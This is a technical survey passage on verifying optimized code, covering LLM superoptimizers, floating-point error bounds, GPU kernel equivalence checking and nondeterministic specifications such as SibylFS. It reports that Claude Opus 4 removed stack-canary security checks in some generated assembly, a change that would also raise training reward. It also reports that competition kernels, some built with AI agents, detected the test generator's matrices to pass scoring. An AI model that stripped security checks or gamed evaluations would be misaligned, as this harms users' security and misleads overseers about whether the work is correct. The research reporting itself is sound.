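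The same approach works for translation between languages. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, had a language model translate 519 C programs into Rust. They compiled both versions to LLVM's intermediate language, where AI agents tried to prove in Rocq (formerly Coq) that the Rust version refines the C one. Because the two languages store data differently, a C array may become a Rust structure that points to the data, so the proof maps both to the same abstract list, as an abstraction function would. The agents proved 486 translations correct, at an average of 23 minutes and $2.91 each. Their tool also found three wrong translations that two earlier tools had missed.

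### Language models as superoptimizers

Language models can also search for faster code. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) collected 8,072 C programs from programming contests, compiled them with GCC at its highest standard optimization level, and asked 23 models to write faster assembly. The programs averaged 130 lines and included loops, while earlier collections for superoptimizers had only loop-free programs of up to about 15 lines.

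| Model | Programs that passed all tests | Average speed-up over GCC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.0% | 1.13× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | 61.4% | 1.10× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43× |
| SuperCoder | 95.0% | 1.46× |

SuperCoder is the Qwen model after reinforcement learning that rewarded speed only if the program passed every test. Programs that failed or were slower count as 1× in the averages. Taking the best of eight attempts raised the speed-up to 1.93×. In one example, Claude Opus 4 replaced a loop that counted 1 bits with the processor's single instruction for the task.

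The evidence that these programs are correct is much weaker than for Souper's optimizations. Existing equivalence checkers could not handle the programs' loops and branches, so Wei and colleagues relied on about nine tests per program. The tests ran 96.2% of the lines on average, but nobody knows how many of the passing programs are wrong on other inputs.

Claude Opus 4 removed a security check in about a quarter of its passing programs, and even a full proof that the outputs match would have missed this. GCC had added *stack canaries* to the programs, which are secret values that a program checks before a function returns so that it can stop if an attacker has overwritten the memory beside them. Without the check, the program gives the same output on ordinary inputs and does less work, so removing it would also increase the training reward.

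Other researchers let a language model make suggestions and check them with a solver or proof. Liao and colleagues cite LPO, a 2026 tool that uses language models to find small optimizations LLVM misses, then formally verifies them.

### Searches with a complete check of their own

For some problems, a special-purpose checker can avoid a general solver's weaknesses. CryptOpt (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) searches for fast assembly for the arithmetic code that Fiat-Crypto generates, which has no branches or loops and always accesses memory in the same pattern. The search randomly reorders independent operations or picks other instructions for them, times each version on the actual processor, and keeps any change that doesn't make the program slower.

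A separate checker then runs both the assembly and Fiat-Crypto's program on symbols, as SAW does, and rewrites the resulting expressions into a standard form, so that x + y and y + x look the same. If the outputs match, it accepts the assembly. Kuepper and colleagues proved in Coq that the checker never accepts assembly that computes something different from Fiat-Crypto's program. Users don't have to trust the search, a C compiler or an SMT solver, but they still have to trust the model of the processor. The search found multiplication routines for the curve behind X25519 that were the fastest known at the time on recent Intel processors.

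*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that searched for short routines to sort a few numbers. AlphaDev built programs one instruction at a time and scored them by their outputs on test inputs and by their length or speed. Its routine for three numbers takes 17 instructions instead of 18, and its routine for five takes 42 instead of 46. The LLVM project added the routines to its standard C++ library.

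The code for three numbers can be shortened because an earlier step in the program puts B and C in order, so that B ≤ C. The smallest of A, B and C is then the smaller of A and B, and the comparison with C is unnecessary. Without that earlier step, the shortened code would be wrong.

Tests can prove a sorting routine for a fixed number of items correct, which they could not do for a routine that averages two numbers. The sorting code only compares and copies values, so it treats 300, −5, 20 exactly as it treats 3, 1, 2. Its behavior depends only on the order of the inputs and which of them are equal. Three numbers have 13 such arrangements and five have 541. A routine that correctly sorts one example of each arrangement therefore sorts every input of that length. The reference is a naive sorting program, or just the requirement that the output be the input's values in increasing order.

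### Matrix multiplication as an identity

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4 × 4 case to 49. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (Fawzi and colleagues, 2022) found a scheme with 47, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) found one with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. It uses language models to repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic evaluator to score the results.

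All these schemes have the same form. Each multiplication combines a weighted sum of entries of A with a weighted sum of entries of B, and each entry of the result is a weighted sum of these products. In Strassen's method, for example, two of the products are a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. Adding them makes the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel and leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the correct top right entry. A short program can check a whole scheme like this:

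```python
from itertools import product

def correct(U, V, W, n):
    for i, j, k, l, p, q in product(range(n), repeat=6):
        total = sum(u[i][j] * v[k][l] * w[p][q]
                    for u, v, w in zip(U, V, W))
        wanted = 1 if (i == p and j == k and l == q) else 0
        if total != wanted:
            return False
    return True
```

For each multiplication, `U` and `V` hold the weights of the entries of A and B, and `W` holds the product's weight in each entry of the result. The loop collects the coefficient of every term a_ij × b_kl in every entry of the result and compares it with the coefficient in the schoolbook formula. For 4 × 4 matrices that is 4,096 comparisons. If all the coefficients agree, the two formulas give the same result for every input. This is true even if the entries are themselves matrices, because the scheme always multiplies entries of A on the left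 by entries of B on the right. Programs can therefore apply the scheme to the blocks of larger matrices.

The weights have to be exact. AlphaEvolve's search adjusted them as floating-point numbers, which gave only approximately correct schemes, and then rounded them to integers or half-integers so that the identity could hold exactly. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme passes only if the program compares the totals modulo 2, so the reference must specify which arithmetic to use, as it did for the average of two bytes. With ordinary floating-point entries, even an exact scheme rounds in different places from the schoolbook method, so the two programs can return slightly different matrices.

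## What replaces equality when arithmetic is rounded?

Most programs store fractional numbers in 64-bit *floating point*, which keeps 53 binary digits of each number, or about 16 decimal digits. After each operation the processor rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. Near 10^16 the storable numbers are 2 apart, so 10^16 + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the rule for ties rounds it to 10^16. As a result, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1.

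Optimizers reorder additions all the time, because a processor with vector instructions can do several at once. Take the list 10^16, 1, 3, 1, −10^16, whose sum is 5:

- A loop that adds from left to right reaches 10^16, then 10^16 + 4, which the next 1 leaves unchanged, and returns 4.
- A vectorized loop adds the first and third items in one total and the second and fourth in another. The totals are 10^16 + 4 and 2. It combines them, adds the last item and returns 6.

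The two loops are not equal, and neither is exact. If the left-to-right loop were the specification, the vectorized loop would have to reproduce its rounding errors.

### A specification over the real numbers

The usual remedy is to specify the result over the real numbers, where order does not matter, and to prove for each program how far its result can be from that specification. The proof starts from what one operation guarantees. If nothing overflows, the computed sum of a and b is

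(a + b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

where u, the *unit roundoff*, is 2^−53, or about 1.1 × 10^−16. Each addition can have a different δ. For four numbers, the left-to-right loop computes

(((x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁) + x₃)(1 + δ₂) + x₄)(1 + δ₃).

Multiplying out, x₁ and x₂ each pick up three factors of the form 1 + δ, x₃ picks up two and x₄ one. With n numbers, no item picks up more than n − 1 factors, and the product of that many differs from 1 by at most about (n − 1)u. The total error is therefore at most about

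(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

Another program splits the list in half, adds each half in the same way and combines the results:

```python
def pairwise(x):
    if len(x) == 1:
        return x[0]
    m = len(x) // 2
    return pairwise(x[:m]) + pairwise(x[m:])
```

In `pairwise`, each item passes through at most log₂ n additions (rounded up), so log₂ n replaces n − 1 in the error bound. For a million numbers, the factor in front of the sum of magnitudes is 1.1 × 10^−10 for the loop and 2.2 × 10^−15 for `pairwise`, so the bound for `pairwise` is 50,000 times smaller. `pairwise` also suits vector instructions because its two halves don't depend on each other. On a particular list, the loop can still happen to be more accurate.

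These bounds hold for every list, so they usually exceed the error on a particular list. Adding 0.1 a million times in a loop gives about 100,000.0000013. The error is 1.3 × 10^−6, and the bound is 1.1 × 10^−5.

### Four measures of error

In the example above, the vectorized loop returned 6 instead of 5. How bad that is depends on the measure:

| Measure | Definition | Error of the result 6 |
|---|---|---|
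| Absolute error | Distance from the exact result | 1 |
| Relative error | That distance divided by the size of the exact result | 20% |
| Error in units in the last place | That distance, counted in gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers | About 10^15 |
| Backward error | Smallest relative change to the inputs that would make the result exact | At most 10^−16 |

The backward error is tiny because 6 is the exact sum of a list that starts with 10^16 + 1 instead of 10^16. If the inputs came from measurements, nobody could know which of the two lists was right. The relative error is large because the problem is *ill-conditioned*, meaning that a tiny change to the input changes the answer a great deal. Numerical analysts often prove a small backward error for programs that solve linear equations, and measure error in units in the last place for library functions such as sine.

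Equality is still a reasonable requirement for small pieces of code. A specification can require *correct rounding*, meaning the storable number nearest to the exact result, and then all correct programs return the same bits, except perhaps in ties. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) describes RLibm, which automatically generates mathematical functions that meet this requirement. *FloatLib* (2026), a Lean library, connects optimized routines for floating-point operations to complete specifications of their results. Some compiler rewrites also preserve every bit, but they are easy to get wrong. For example, replacing x + 0 with x is wrong when x is negative zero, because −0 + 0 gives +0 in floating point. *LifeJacket* (2016) presents a tool that automatically checks such rewrites in LLVM.

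### How tools find error bounds

Programmers use tools for formulas with dozens of operations, and these tools usually need a range for each input. For example, a program might compute x / (x + 1) for x between 1 and 2.

An *interval* method computes a range and an error bound for each intermediate result. The sum x + 1 is between 2 and 3, so rounding it adds an error of at most 3u. The division passes on at most half of that error, because the tool bounds x / (x + 1)² by 2 / 2², treating the numerator and denominator separately. For the same reason, it bounds the quotient by 1, although the quotient never exceeds 2/3, and so adds another u for rounding. The total error bound is 2.5u.

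A *Taylor* method keeps a symbol for each rounding. The program computes

x / (x + 1) × (1 + δ₂) / (1 + δ₁) ≈ x / (x + 1) × (1 + δ₂ − δ₁),

and the tool bounds the products of δs that this drops separately. Since x / (x + 1) is at most 2/3, the error is at most about 1.33u, roughly half the interval bound. The method gains because it remembers that the top and the bottom contain the same x.

Gappa uses intervals and the user's hints about how to rewrite expressions, and it produces a proof that Coq can check. FPTaylor uses Taylor expansions. Daisy analyses ranges and can also choose a lower precision for some variables. VCFloat2 derives bounds inside Coq, and LAProof is a Coq library of error proofs for basic vector and matrix operations. Programmers can connect the bounds from VCFloat2 and LAProof to proofs about C programs.

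Such proofs build on one another. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) describe VSCL, a Lean library they built with AI agents. Its error bound for matrix multiplication uses the bound for multiplying a matrix by a vector. That bound uses the bound for a dot product, which uses an analysis of sums like the one above. The library has 1.7 million lines, but its bounds assume that no operation overflows or underflows, and the researchers have yet to connect them to the arithmetic of real processors.

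The formula over the real numbers may also be an approximation. A program that simulates a wave computes it only at points on a grid, so it would be slightly wrong even with exact arithmetic. For one such C program, *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2011) gives Coq proofs that bound both this error and the rounding error, using Gappa for the rounding error. Programs also replace functions such as sine with polynomials, and *Dandelion* (2022) describes a checker that certifies such approximations. The checker uses exact fractions, which grew so large that a single multiplication inside the proof checker HOL4 could take six hours. The developers therefore compiled that part of the checker to machine code with CakeML, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

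### Rewriting for accuracy or speed

If the specification is a formula's value over the real numbers, a programmer can make the code more accurate than the original program. For x = 10^16, the formula √(x + 1) − √x gives 0 in 64-bit arithmetic, because x + 1 rounds to x. Over the real numbers it equals 1 / (√(x + 1) + √x), which gives 5 × 10^−9 in the same arithmetic, correct to about 16 digits. Herbie searches for rewrites like this one. It estimates the error on sampled inputs using much higher precision, applies algebraic rules to the operations that lose the most accuracy, and can choose different formulas for different ranges of input. Sampling finds good rewrites, but it doesn't prove how accurate they are on the inputs that weren't sampled.

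An optimizer can also trade accuracy for speed. In *Stochastic Optimization of Floating-Point Programs with Tunable Precision* (2014), Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken adapted their superoptimizer STOKE to accept programs whose results differ from the original's by up to a chosen number of units in the last place. It found lower-precision versions of functions in Intel's mathematical library that ran up to six times as fast, and sped up a ray tracer by more than 30%. For most of these programs no tool could prove the error bound, so they used a second random search to look for inputs with large errors.

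Ordinary compilers offer "fast-math" options, which let them reorder operations as if floating-point numbers were real numbers. One common step replaces a multiplication and an addition with a *fused* instruction that rounds only once. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 × 10 − 1 gives 0 with two roundings and 5.6 × 10^−17 with one. The fused result is more accurate, because the stored value of 0.1 is slightly too large, which puts its exact product with 10 slightly above 1. *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs* (Tekriwal and Sarracino, 2025) presents a preliminary Rocq proof of this one step for the expression a × b + c in LLVM.

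Fast math is harder to support in a compiler with a correctness proof, because the proof normally guarantees that the compiled program gives the same results as the source program. Becker, Darulova and colleagues addressed this for CakeML with a language called Icing (2019). The programmer marks the parts of a program that the compiler may rewrite, and the meaning of those parts becomes a set of results, one for each way of applying the allowed rewrites. The compiled program must produce one of these results, but the theorem does not limit how far apart they are. RealCake, a later extension of CakeML, adds an error analysis and relates the optimized machine code to the source program evaluated with real-number arithmetic.

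### Why closeness is weaker than equality

Refinement proofs can be chained without loss, but errors add up along a chain. If the code stays within 0.01 of a middle description that stays within 0.01 of the top one, the code is only guaranteed to stay within 0.02 of the top one. Later steps can also magnify earlier errors. If each of ten steps doubles the error it receives and adds an error e, the final error can reach 1,023e.

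A branch can turn a tiny rounding error into a large one. Suppose a program adds 10^16, 1 and −10^16, then prints "in credit" if the total is above 0 and "not in credit" otherwise. The exact total is 1, but the left-to-right loop gets 0 and prints the wrong message. A prover must show that the total is never closer to 0 than the error bound, or the specification must accept either message for totals that close. PRECiSA, an analysis tool that produces proof certificates, includes errors from wrongly taken branches in its bounds.

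Worst-case bounds can also be too loose to use. Programs on graphics processors (GPUs) often use 32-bit numbers, for which u is 6 × 10^−8. At that precision, the error bound for a left-to-right sum of 17 million terms equals the sum of the terms' magnitudes. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, this happens at 256 terms. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) write in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that the worst-case errors of reordered tensor computations are huge, but only for contrived inputs, and so are of little use to programmers. Fountoulakis and colleagues conclude that a program that exceeds a proved bound should be rejected, but one that stays within it may still be poor.

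Bounds that assume rounding errors behave randomly are tighter, but a particular input can break that assumption. Sampling gives no bound at all.

### Tensor programs over the real numbers

A *tensor* is an array with any number of axes, such as a list (one axis) or a table (two). Machine-learning models consist largely of tensor operations, and most tools that check optimized versions of them prove equality over the real numbers and ignore rounding.

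Compilers for such models follow fixed rules to replace groups of operations with ones that need less computation, and each rule has to work for tensors of every size and number of axes. Checking a rule only on small cases can miss an error. For example, one side of a rule might keep the first half of a tensor along each axis while the other keeps every second element along each axis, and both then set to zero every element whose indices are all at least 1. For a list, both sides give the first element followed by zeros. For a 4 × 4 table, the first row and column of each result survive, but the first row holds the elements from columns 0 and 1 on one side and from columns 0 and 2 on the other.

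*TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the form of each rule to work out how many axes are enough to check. If a counterexample exists with more axes, one must also exist with that number, so an SMT solver only has to consider a few cases, and usually just one. The proofs hold for axes of any size. Arora and colleagues proved 115 of the 175 rules in one part of XLA, Google's compiler for machine learning, 108 of them in under a second each. They also proved a more general form of a rule that XLA's developers had restricted, with a comment that "we cowardly refuse to think about" the remaining case. However, the tool treats fractional numbers as real numbers and cannot reason efficiently about their precision, so a rule it proves may still change the rounding.

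The next level down is the *GPU kernel*, a function that thousands of threads run at once. Driscoll and colleagues built Volta to prove that two kernels compute the same result. Like SAW, Volta runs each kernel on symbols to get a formula for its result. It follows only one order of execution for the threads. Driscoll and colleagues proved, partly in the proof checker Agda, that if this run has no memory conflicts between threads and no deadlock, every other order gives the same formula. Volta then compares the two kernels' formulas.

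Their main example is *softmax*, which turns numbers x₁, …, xₙ into e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + … + e^xₙ), a set of positive shares that add up to 1. The naive kernel follows the formula. FlashAttention, a fast method in wide use, instead keeps a running maximum M and divides the top and bottom of the fraction by e^M:

```python
m, d = float("-inf"), 0.0
for v in x:
    new = max(m, v)
    d = d * exp(m - new) + exp(v - new)
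    m = new
y = [exp(v - m) / d for v in x]
```

Over the real numbers, the factor e^M cancels, so the naive and fast kernels give the same result. In 32-bit arithmetic they can differ. For the inputs 89 and 88, e^89 is too large for the format, so the naive kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number" for the first share. The fast kernel returns 0.73, the correct value. The reference is therefore the naive program evaluated over the real numbers. The same program run on a GPU would be a wrong specification, as was the average of two bytes computed in 8 bits.

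Volta checked every kernel in the evaluation within three minutes, including three matrix multiplications by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a convolution that other language models had optimized over 13 rounds until it ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. It also rejected three kernels from a well-known tutorial because their threads rely on synchronization that NVIDIA no longer guarantees. Volta requires all sizes in advance and compares only the first block of threads in each kernel, assuming the other blocks behave the same way.

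Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, check whole programs that mix kernels with PyTorch operations. Their tool, Dirigo, picks one element of the output and uses an SMT solver to compare the two programs' values for it on every input, whereas a test compares every output element on one input. They ran Dirigo on 6,988 programs written by AI agents that had passed tests against a reference, and found bugs in 600. Of these, 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for instance through memory conflicts, and 226 computed the wrong result. Dirigo detected 218 of the 226 wrong results with the first output element it tried.

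One of the 226 shows how a tolerance can hide a bug. The program adds up 64 minimums and applies GELU, which is nearly 0 for very negative numbers. The optimized kernel stopped its loop one step early and added only 32. On random inputs, both sums were so negative that GELU returned nearly 0 for each. The largest difference across 400,000 sampled outputs was 0.0005, within the test's tolerance of 0.01. An input with larger positive values makes the error obvious.

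Dirigo cannot find errors caused by insufficient precision, since it also treats floating-point numbers as real numbers. Of the programs without a reported bug, 1,646 agreed with the reference at every output element, while Dirigo ran out of time on 1,175 and could not handle 1,872. By default it also treats GELU and an approximation of it as equal, so the relation it proves is looser than equality over the real numbers.

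### Checking answers instead of programs

Fountoulakis and colleagues studied rounding in kernels from a public competition in the summer of 2026. The task was to factor a matrix A into Q × R, where Q's columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and R is zero below the diagonal. The competition's checker measured how far QᵀA was from R and how far QᵀQ was from the identity matrix, rather than comparing the results with those of a reference program. For an n × n matrix, the allowed distance for QᵀQ was 100 × n × 2^−23, or about 0.012 when n is 1,024.

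The winner ran 107 times as fast as the baseline, which calls NVIDIA's own routine. Fountoulakis and colleagues then ran the five best entries on 1,050 test cases from the competition's own generator, with the same checker:

| Entry | Failures in the competition's 12 scored cases | Failures in 1,050 audit cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 155 |
| 2nd | 0 | 46 |
| 3rd | 0 | 327 |
| 4th | 0 | 3 |
| 5th | 0 | 357 |
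| Baseline | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five entries contained code that recognized how the generator built certain matrices. One factored only 768 of 1,024 columns when it detected a nearly redundant matrix. At least two participants with highly ranked kernels were new to the problem and had built their kernels with AI coding agents.

The competition's accuracy requirement was sound, but the organizers applied it to only a few inputs. A program can apply such a requirement to every answer it returns. Alan Turing described a way to do this for matrix inversion in 1948. If B is the computed inverse of A, the distance between A × B and the identity matrix limits the relative error of B. With single numbers, if A is 3 and B is 0.33, then A × B is 0.99, so B is within 1% of the true inverse. Anyone relying on the answer then needs a proof only about the check, including its rounding, and not about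 the program that found the answer. The check adds a matrix multiplication to every run. If the check fails, the program can fall back on a slower routine. The fourth-ranked entry already had such a routine for some inputs, and in the audit all three of its failures came from its fast methods.

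## When should a specification leave choices open?

Two correct programs can return different answers even when nothing is rounded. Suppose a program has to find the position of 5 in the sorted list 2, 5, 5, 5, 9, counting from 0. It could scan from the left, or start in the middle and keep halving the range:

```python
def scan(a, x):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        if a[i] == x:
            return i
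    return None

def binary(a, x):
    lo, hi = 0, len(a) - 1
    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if a[mid] == x:
            return mid
        if a[mid] < x:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
    return None
```

The scan returns 1. The binary search looks at position 2 first, finds a 5 there and returns 2. If `scan` is the specification, `binary` is wrong. But a specification can also describe which results are acceptable, without computing one:

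```python
def allowed(a, x, result):
    if result is None:
        return x not in a
    return 0 <= result < len(a) and a[result] == x
```

This specification accepts 1, 2 and 3, so both programs refine it. It is *nondeterministic*, meaning that it allows several outcomes for the same input and leaves the choice to the implementer. MIT's course text *Designing Specifications* (2023) calls such specifications "underdetermined" instead, because code that satisfies one usually behaves the same way every time, as `binary` does.

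A specification is *overspecified* if it rules out acceptable programs and *underspecified* if it allows unacceptable ones. Which one applies can depend on the caller. Suppose a caller counts the 5s by walking right from the returned position. It counts three from position 1 but only two from position 2, so `allowed` is underspecified for this caller. `scan` is overspecified for a caller that can use any matching record.

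### The case for a reference that anyone can run

In *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, Fuchs (1992) considered incorrect software the most serious problem in the field, and the long delay between writing a specification and validating it one of the main causes. If users can't run the specification, they can't try anything until the program is finished, when its designers have already made most of their decisions. An executable specification lets users object earlier, even if they are uncomfortable with formal notation.

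A deterministic reference has further advantages. Any programmer can read `scan`, and a test only needs to compare two outputs for equality. Callers also get repeatable results. Slides from CppCon (2023), a C++ conference, describe a database that sorts data and caches the result. If records with equal keys come out in a random order, the cached copy matches less often. In cryptography, a deterministic reference usually excludes no valid outputs, because the standard already fixes every byte.

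### The case for describing the result

Fuchs was replying to Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones, who had argued in 1989 that specifications should state the properties a system must have, without the algorithmic detail needed to make the specifications run. According to Fuchs, they held that proving a general property of a specification is much more powerful than running test cases. They also warned that a runnable specification may produce one particular result where several would be acceptable, and may tempt implementers to copy its structure. Verifying code against it can also be harder if the two use different data structures.

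Sorting records that share a key can have more than one correct result. For example, sorting (2, b), (2, c), (1, a) by number can give a, b, c or a, c, b. An insertion sort keeps b before c, but a quicksort may not. If the reference happens to use insertion sort, keeping b before c becomes a requirement, even though it is only an accident of that algorithm. Similarly, a reference memory allocator that always returns the lowest free address rules out a faster one that reuses the most recently released block, and a reference that runs threads in turn rules out any other schedule.

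Loose specifications are also easier to revise. By MIT's rule, callers are safe if a new specification accepts every input the old one did and allows no results that the old one did not. A library can therefore change its specification from "any position" to "the lowest position" without breaking callers, but the reverse change is not safe.

Users may come to depend on one behavior even when the documentation leaves the choice open. The C++ function `std::sort` makes no promise about the order of equal elements. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022) recounts that when engineers wanted to replace the algorithm behind it in LLVM's C++ library, they found users who relied on the old order. LLVM's *Unspecified Behavior Randomization* reports that a couple of thousand tests at Google depended on how sorting and selection algorithms treated ties. Many programmers had stored a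 program's output and compared later runs with it, and the CppCon slides say that fixing all such tests took a year. LLVM added an optional setting that shuffles the elements before sorting, so that code relying on tie order fails early. The setting adds running time, and results differ between runs unless the user fixes the random seed.

### What changes in the proof

If the specification is `scan`, the prover has to show that the fast program's result equals the reference's. If it is `allowed`, the result only has to belong to the set of permitted ones, which for our list is {1, 2, 3}. Two programs that satisfy `allowed` may return different results, so a proof about a caller has to work for every permitted result. For example, the caller that counts 5s has to walk in both directions from the result.

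At each step the prover must also name a permitted choice that matches what the code did. For the binary search this is easy, because the choice is `mid` and the code has just checked that `a[mid]` equals x. In IronFleet's lock service, the specification allows a step if some host joins the history, so when a host accepts the lock, the prover names that host. If an SMT solver cannot find the choice, the prover has to supply it as a hint.

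Code with no results refines any specification, so the seL4 proofs also need a separate condition on failure. In the scheme Daum and colleagues describe, each set of results carries a flag, and code that fails returns the empty set with the flag raised.

### Specifications that useless code satisfies

Suppose the writer of a search specification adds a *precondition*, a condition that the input must meet, to require a sorted list. If she mistakenly requires each item to be less than the next, instead of less than or equal to it, the list 2, 5, 5, 5, 9 doesn't meet the precondition. For such inputs, as MIT explains, the implementation may do anything, including never finish. If she also requires x to occur at least twice, no input qualifies, so every program satisfies the specification, which is then called *vacuous*.

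A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. If it is just "return a position that holds x", then in our list 9 has one permitted answer, 5 has three and 7 has none. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) classifies the steps of network protocols by the same count. A step is well specified if it has one permitted next state, a "fork" if it has several, and a "gap" if it has none. If a proof covers only runs that return, a program that loops forever passes for 7 and for every other input. If the proof must also show that the program returns, no program passes, and the prover at least notices that something is wrong.

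The usual loophole in a server specification is that a server can satisfy every rule about the messages it sends by sending none. Hawblitzel and colleagues therefore proved liveness separately.

Verifiers usually do not warn when a specification leaves too much open. In *Spec-Harness* (2026), a language model had to specify a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The model's specification covered only lowercase input and required only that the result be a capital letter, so a method that turned every lowercase letter into "A" would satisfy it. It also excluded valid inputs such as "+". The verifier accepted this specification, and would have accepted one that required nothing.

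*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports some model-written specifications that were too loose and others that were too strict. For a task in which the paired numbers must have no common factor, GPT-5.3-Codex required only that they not both be even, a condition that 3 and 6 satisfy. On another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated specification that rejected correct solutions, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler one.

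Small details of the language also matter. Without `0 <= result`, the function `allowed` would accept −2 for our list, because Python counts negative positions from the end and position −2 holds a 5. *AuXSpec* (2026), a system in which language models write specifications in Lean, has a rule against operations that return a value when there should be no answer, such as reading past the end of a list.

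### SibylFS: an oracle for file systems

A *test oracle* is a program that decides whether an observed result is correct. If the reference is deterministic, the oracle runs it and compares the results. A nondeterministic specification may leave several possibilities open after one observation, so the oracle has to track all of them.

*SibylFS* (Ridge, Sheets and colleagues, 2015) presents such an oracle for file systems. The interface that programs use to open, rename and delete files follows POSIX, a standard for Unix-like operating systems, but it has no single reference implementation, according to MIT's lecture notes on *SibylFS*. The systems differ, often legitimately. For example, renaming a file to the name of a directory that isn't empty can cause any of three errors, depending on the order in which the file system makes its checks.

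The specification is a function that takes an abstract state of the file system and an event, such as a call or its return value, and gives the finite set of states that may follow. The oracle starts with one state, an empty file system. At each event it applies the function to every state it holds and keeps all the results. If none are left, the file system has done something the specification forbids.

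For example, suppose a directory contains one file, f. One process asks to rename f to g while another asks to delete f. If the renaming happens first, the deletion fails and g remains. If the deletion happens first, the renaming fails and the directory is empty. The oracle keeps states for both orders. If the deletion then reports success, the oracle discards the states in which the renaming came first, and a later listing that shows g would match none of the remaining states. The specification covers such overlapping calls, but the tests could not force them to overlap inside a real kernel.

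Listing a directory was harder to specify. Suppose a directory holds a, b and c. A program starts to list it and receives a, then another program deletes b and creates d. The listing must still include c, which is unchanged, and it may include b and d. The specification therefore keeps a "must" set and a "may" set for every open listing. Ridge and colleagues remark that this makes a good specification conceptually more complex than any implementation, which just returns some list of names.

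The SibylFS file system specification is about 6,000 lines long and has separate versions for POSIX, Linux, OS X and FreeBSD. With a single version, one difference between two systems could produce thousands of test failures. In the first OS X test run against the POSIX version, about 5,000 tests failed for the `open` call alone, and finding out why took four to six weeks.

Because the oracle works out what each test may return, nobody has to write down the expected results. The suite has 21,070 tests, including 2,500 generated tests for renaming, for which the official POSIX suite has around 50. Checking all the results took 79 seconds. An earlier project that modelled TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, had to search backwards through possible explanations, and took 2,500 processor-hours to check about 1,000 runs.

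Ridge and colleagues tested more than 40 configurations. On the standard Linux file systems, the oracle rejected only 9 of the 21,070 results, mostly because of the way the tests ran. Elsewhere they found serious faults:

- On OpenZFS for OS X, a program that tried to create a file in a directory it had just deleted went into an endless loop. Nobody could kill it or shut the machine down.
- On a layer that adds POSIX features to the VFAT format, some renamings never released their storage, and the disk could fill up while holding no files.
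- On FreeBSD, one way of opening a symbolic link returned an error but also deleted the link and put a new file in its place. POSIX requires a call that fails to change nothing.

They also found inconsistencies in the POSIX text, which its maintainers then resolved.

The specification leaves out physical disk errors and running out of memory, because these could happen at any time. If it allowed them everywhere, it would accept a file system that returned an error for every call. Because it leaves them out, the oracle would reject a sound file system that reported a real disk fault. Ridge and colleagues showed that such a specification supports machine-checked proofs by proving, for an earlier version, that it determines whether each call succeeds, apart from resource limits. The specification still leaves open details such as which error a failed call returns, how many bytes a read returns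 and the order of a directory listing.

### Between one answer and many

Several arrangements keep most of the convenience of a reference that runs.

The simplest way to test a program against a specification that leaves choices open is to compare outputs *up to an equivalence*, ignoring differences that don't matter. If a search may return the index of any matching element, a test can compare `a[1]` with `a[2]` instead of 1 with 2. If a program may return a set of records in any order, the test can sort both outputs first. An equivalence that ignores too much can hide errors. When sorting the records (1, a), (2, b), (2, c) by number, for example, a test that compares only the numbers would accept (1, a), (2, b), (2, b), which has lost c. The test has to check both that the numbers are in order and that the records are the original ones.

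Another arrangement passes the choice to the reference as an input:

```python
def find(a, x, order):
    for i in order:
        if a[i] == x:
            return i
    return None
```

With the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 this returns 1, and with 2, 0, 1, 3, 4 it returns 2. The function is deterministic, and a fast program is correct if some order makes the two agree. Here too a careless rule is vacuous. `order` must contain every position, because an empty one would justify a program that never finds anything. The same method works for random numbers and readings from outside the program. The newsletter Computer Things suggests treating the temperature as a "virtual input" to a function that reads a sensor, but asks what happens if it changes between the start of the function and the reading. Testers also need to know which choice the fast program made. Ridge and colleagues considered making file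 systems report their internal choices, but decided that this would be impractical for so many file systems.

We can sometimes run the nondeterministic specification itself. Trying every position of our list with `allowed` produces 1, 2 and 3. Fuchs ran Hayes and Jones's examples this way, by generating candidates and testing each one, and got both orders of the tied records. Sorting by trying every arrangement is impractical beyond small inputs, since 20 items have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements. A test only has to check one proposed answer, which takes far less computation. *agile specifications* (2009) argues that progress since Hayes and Jones wrote may make it practical for programs to execute such specifications directly.

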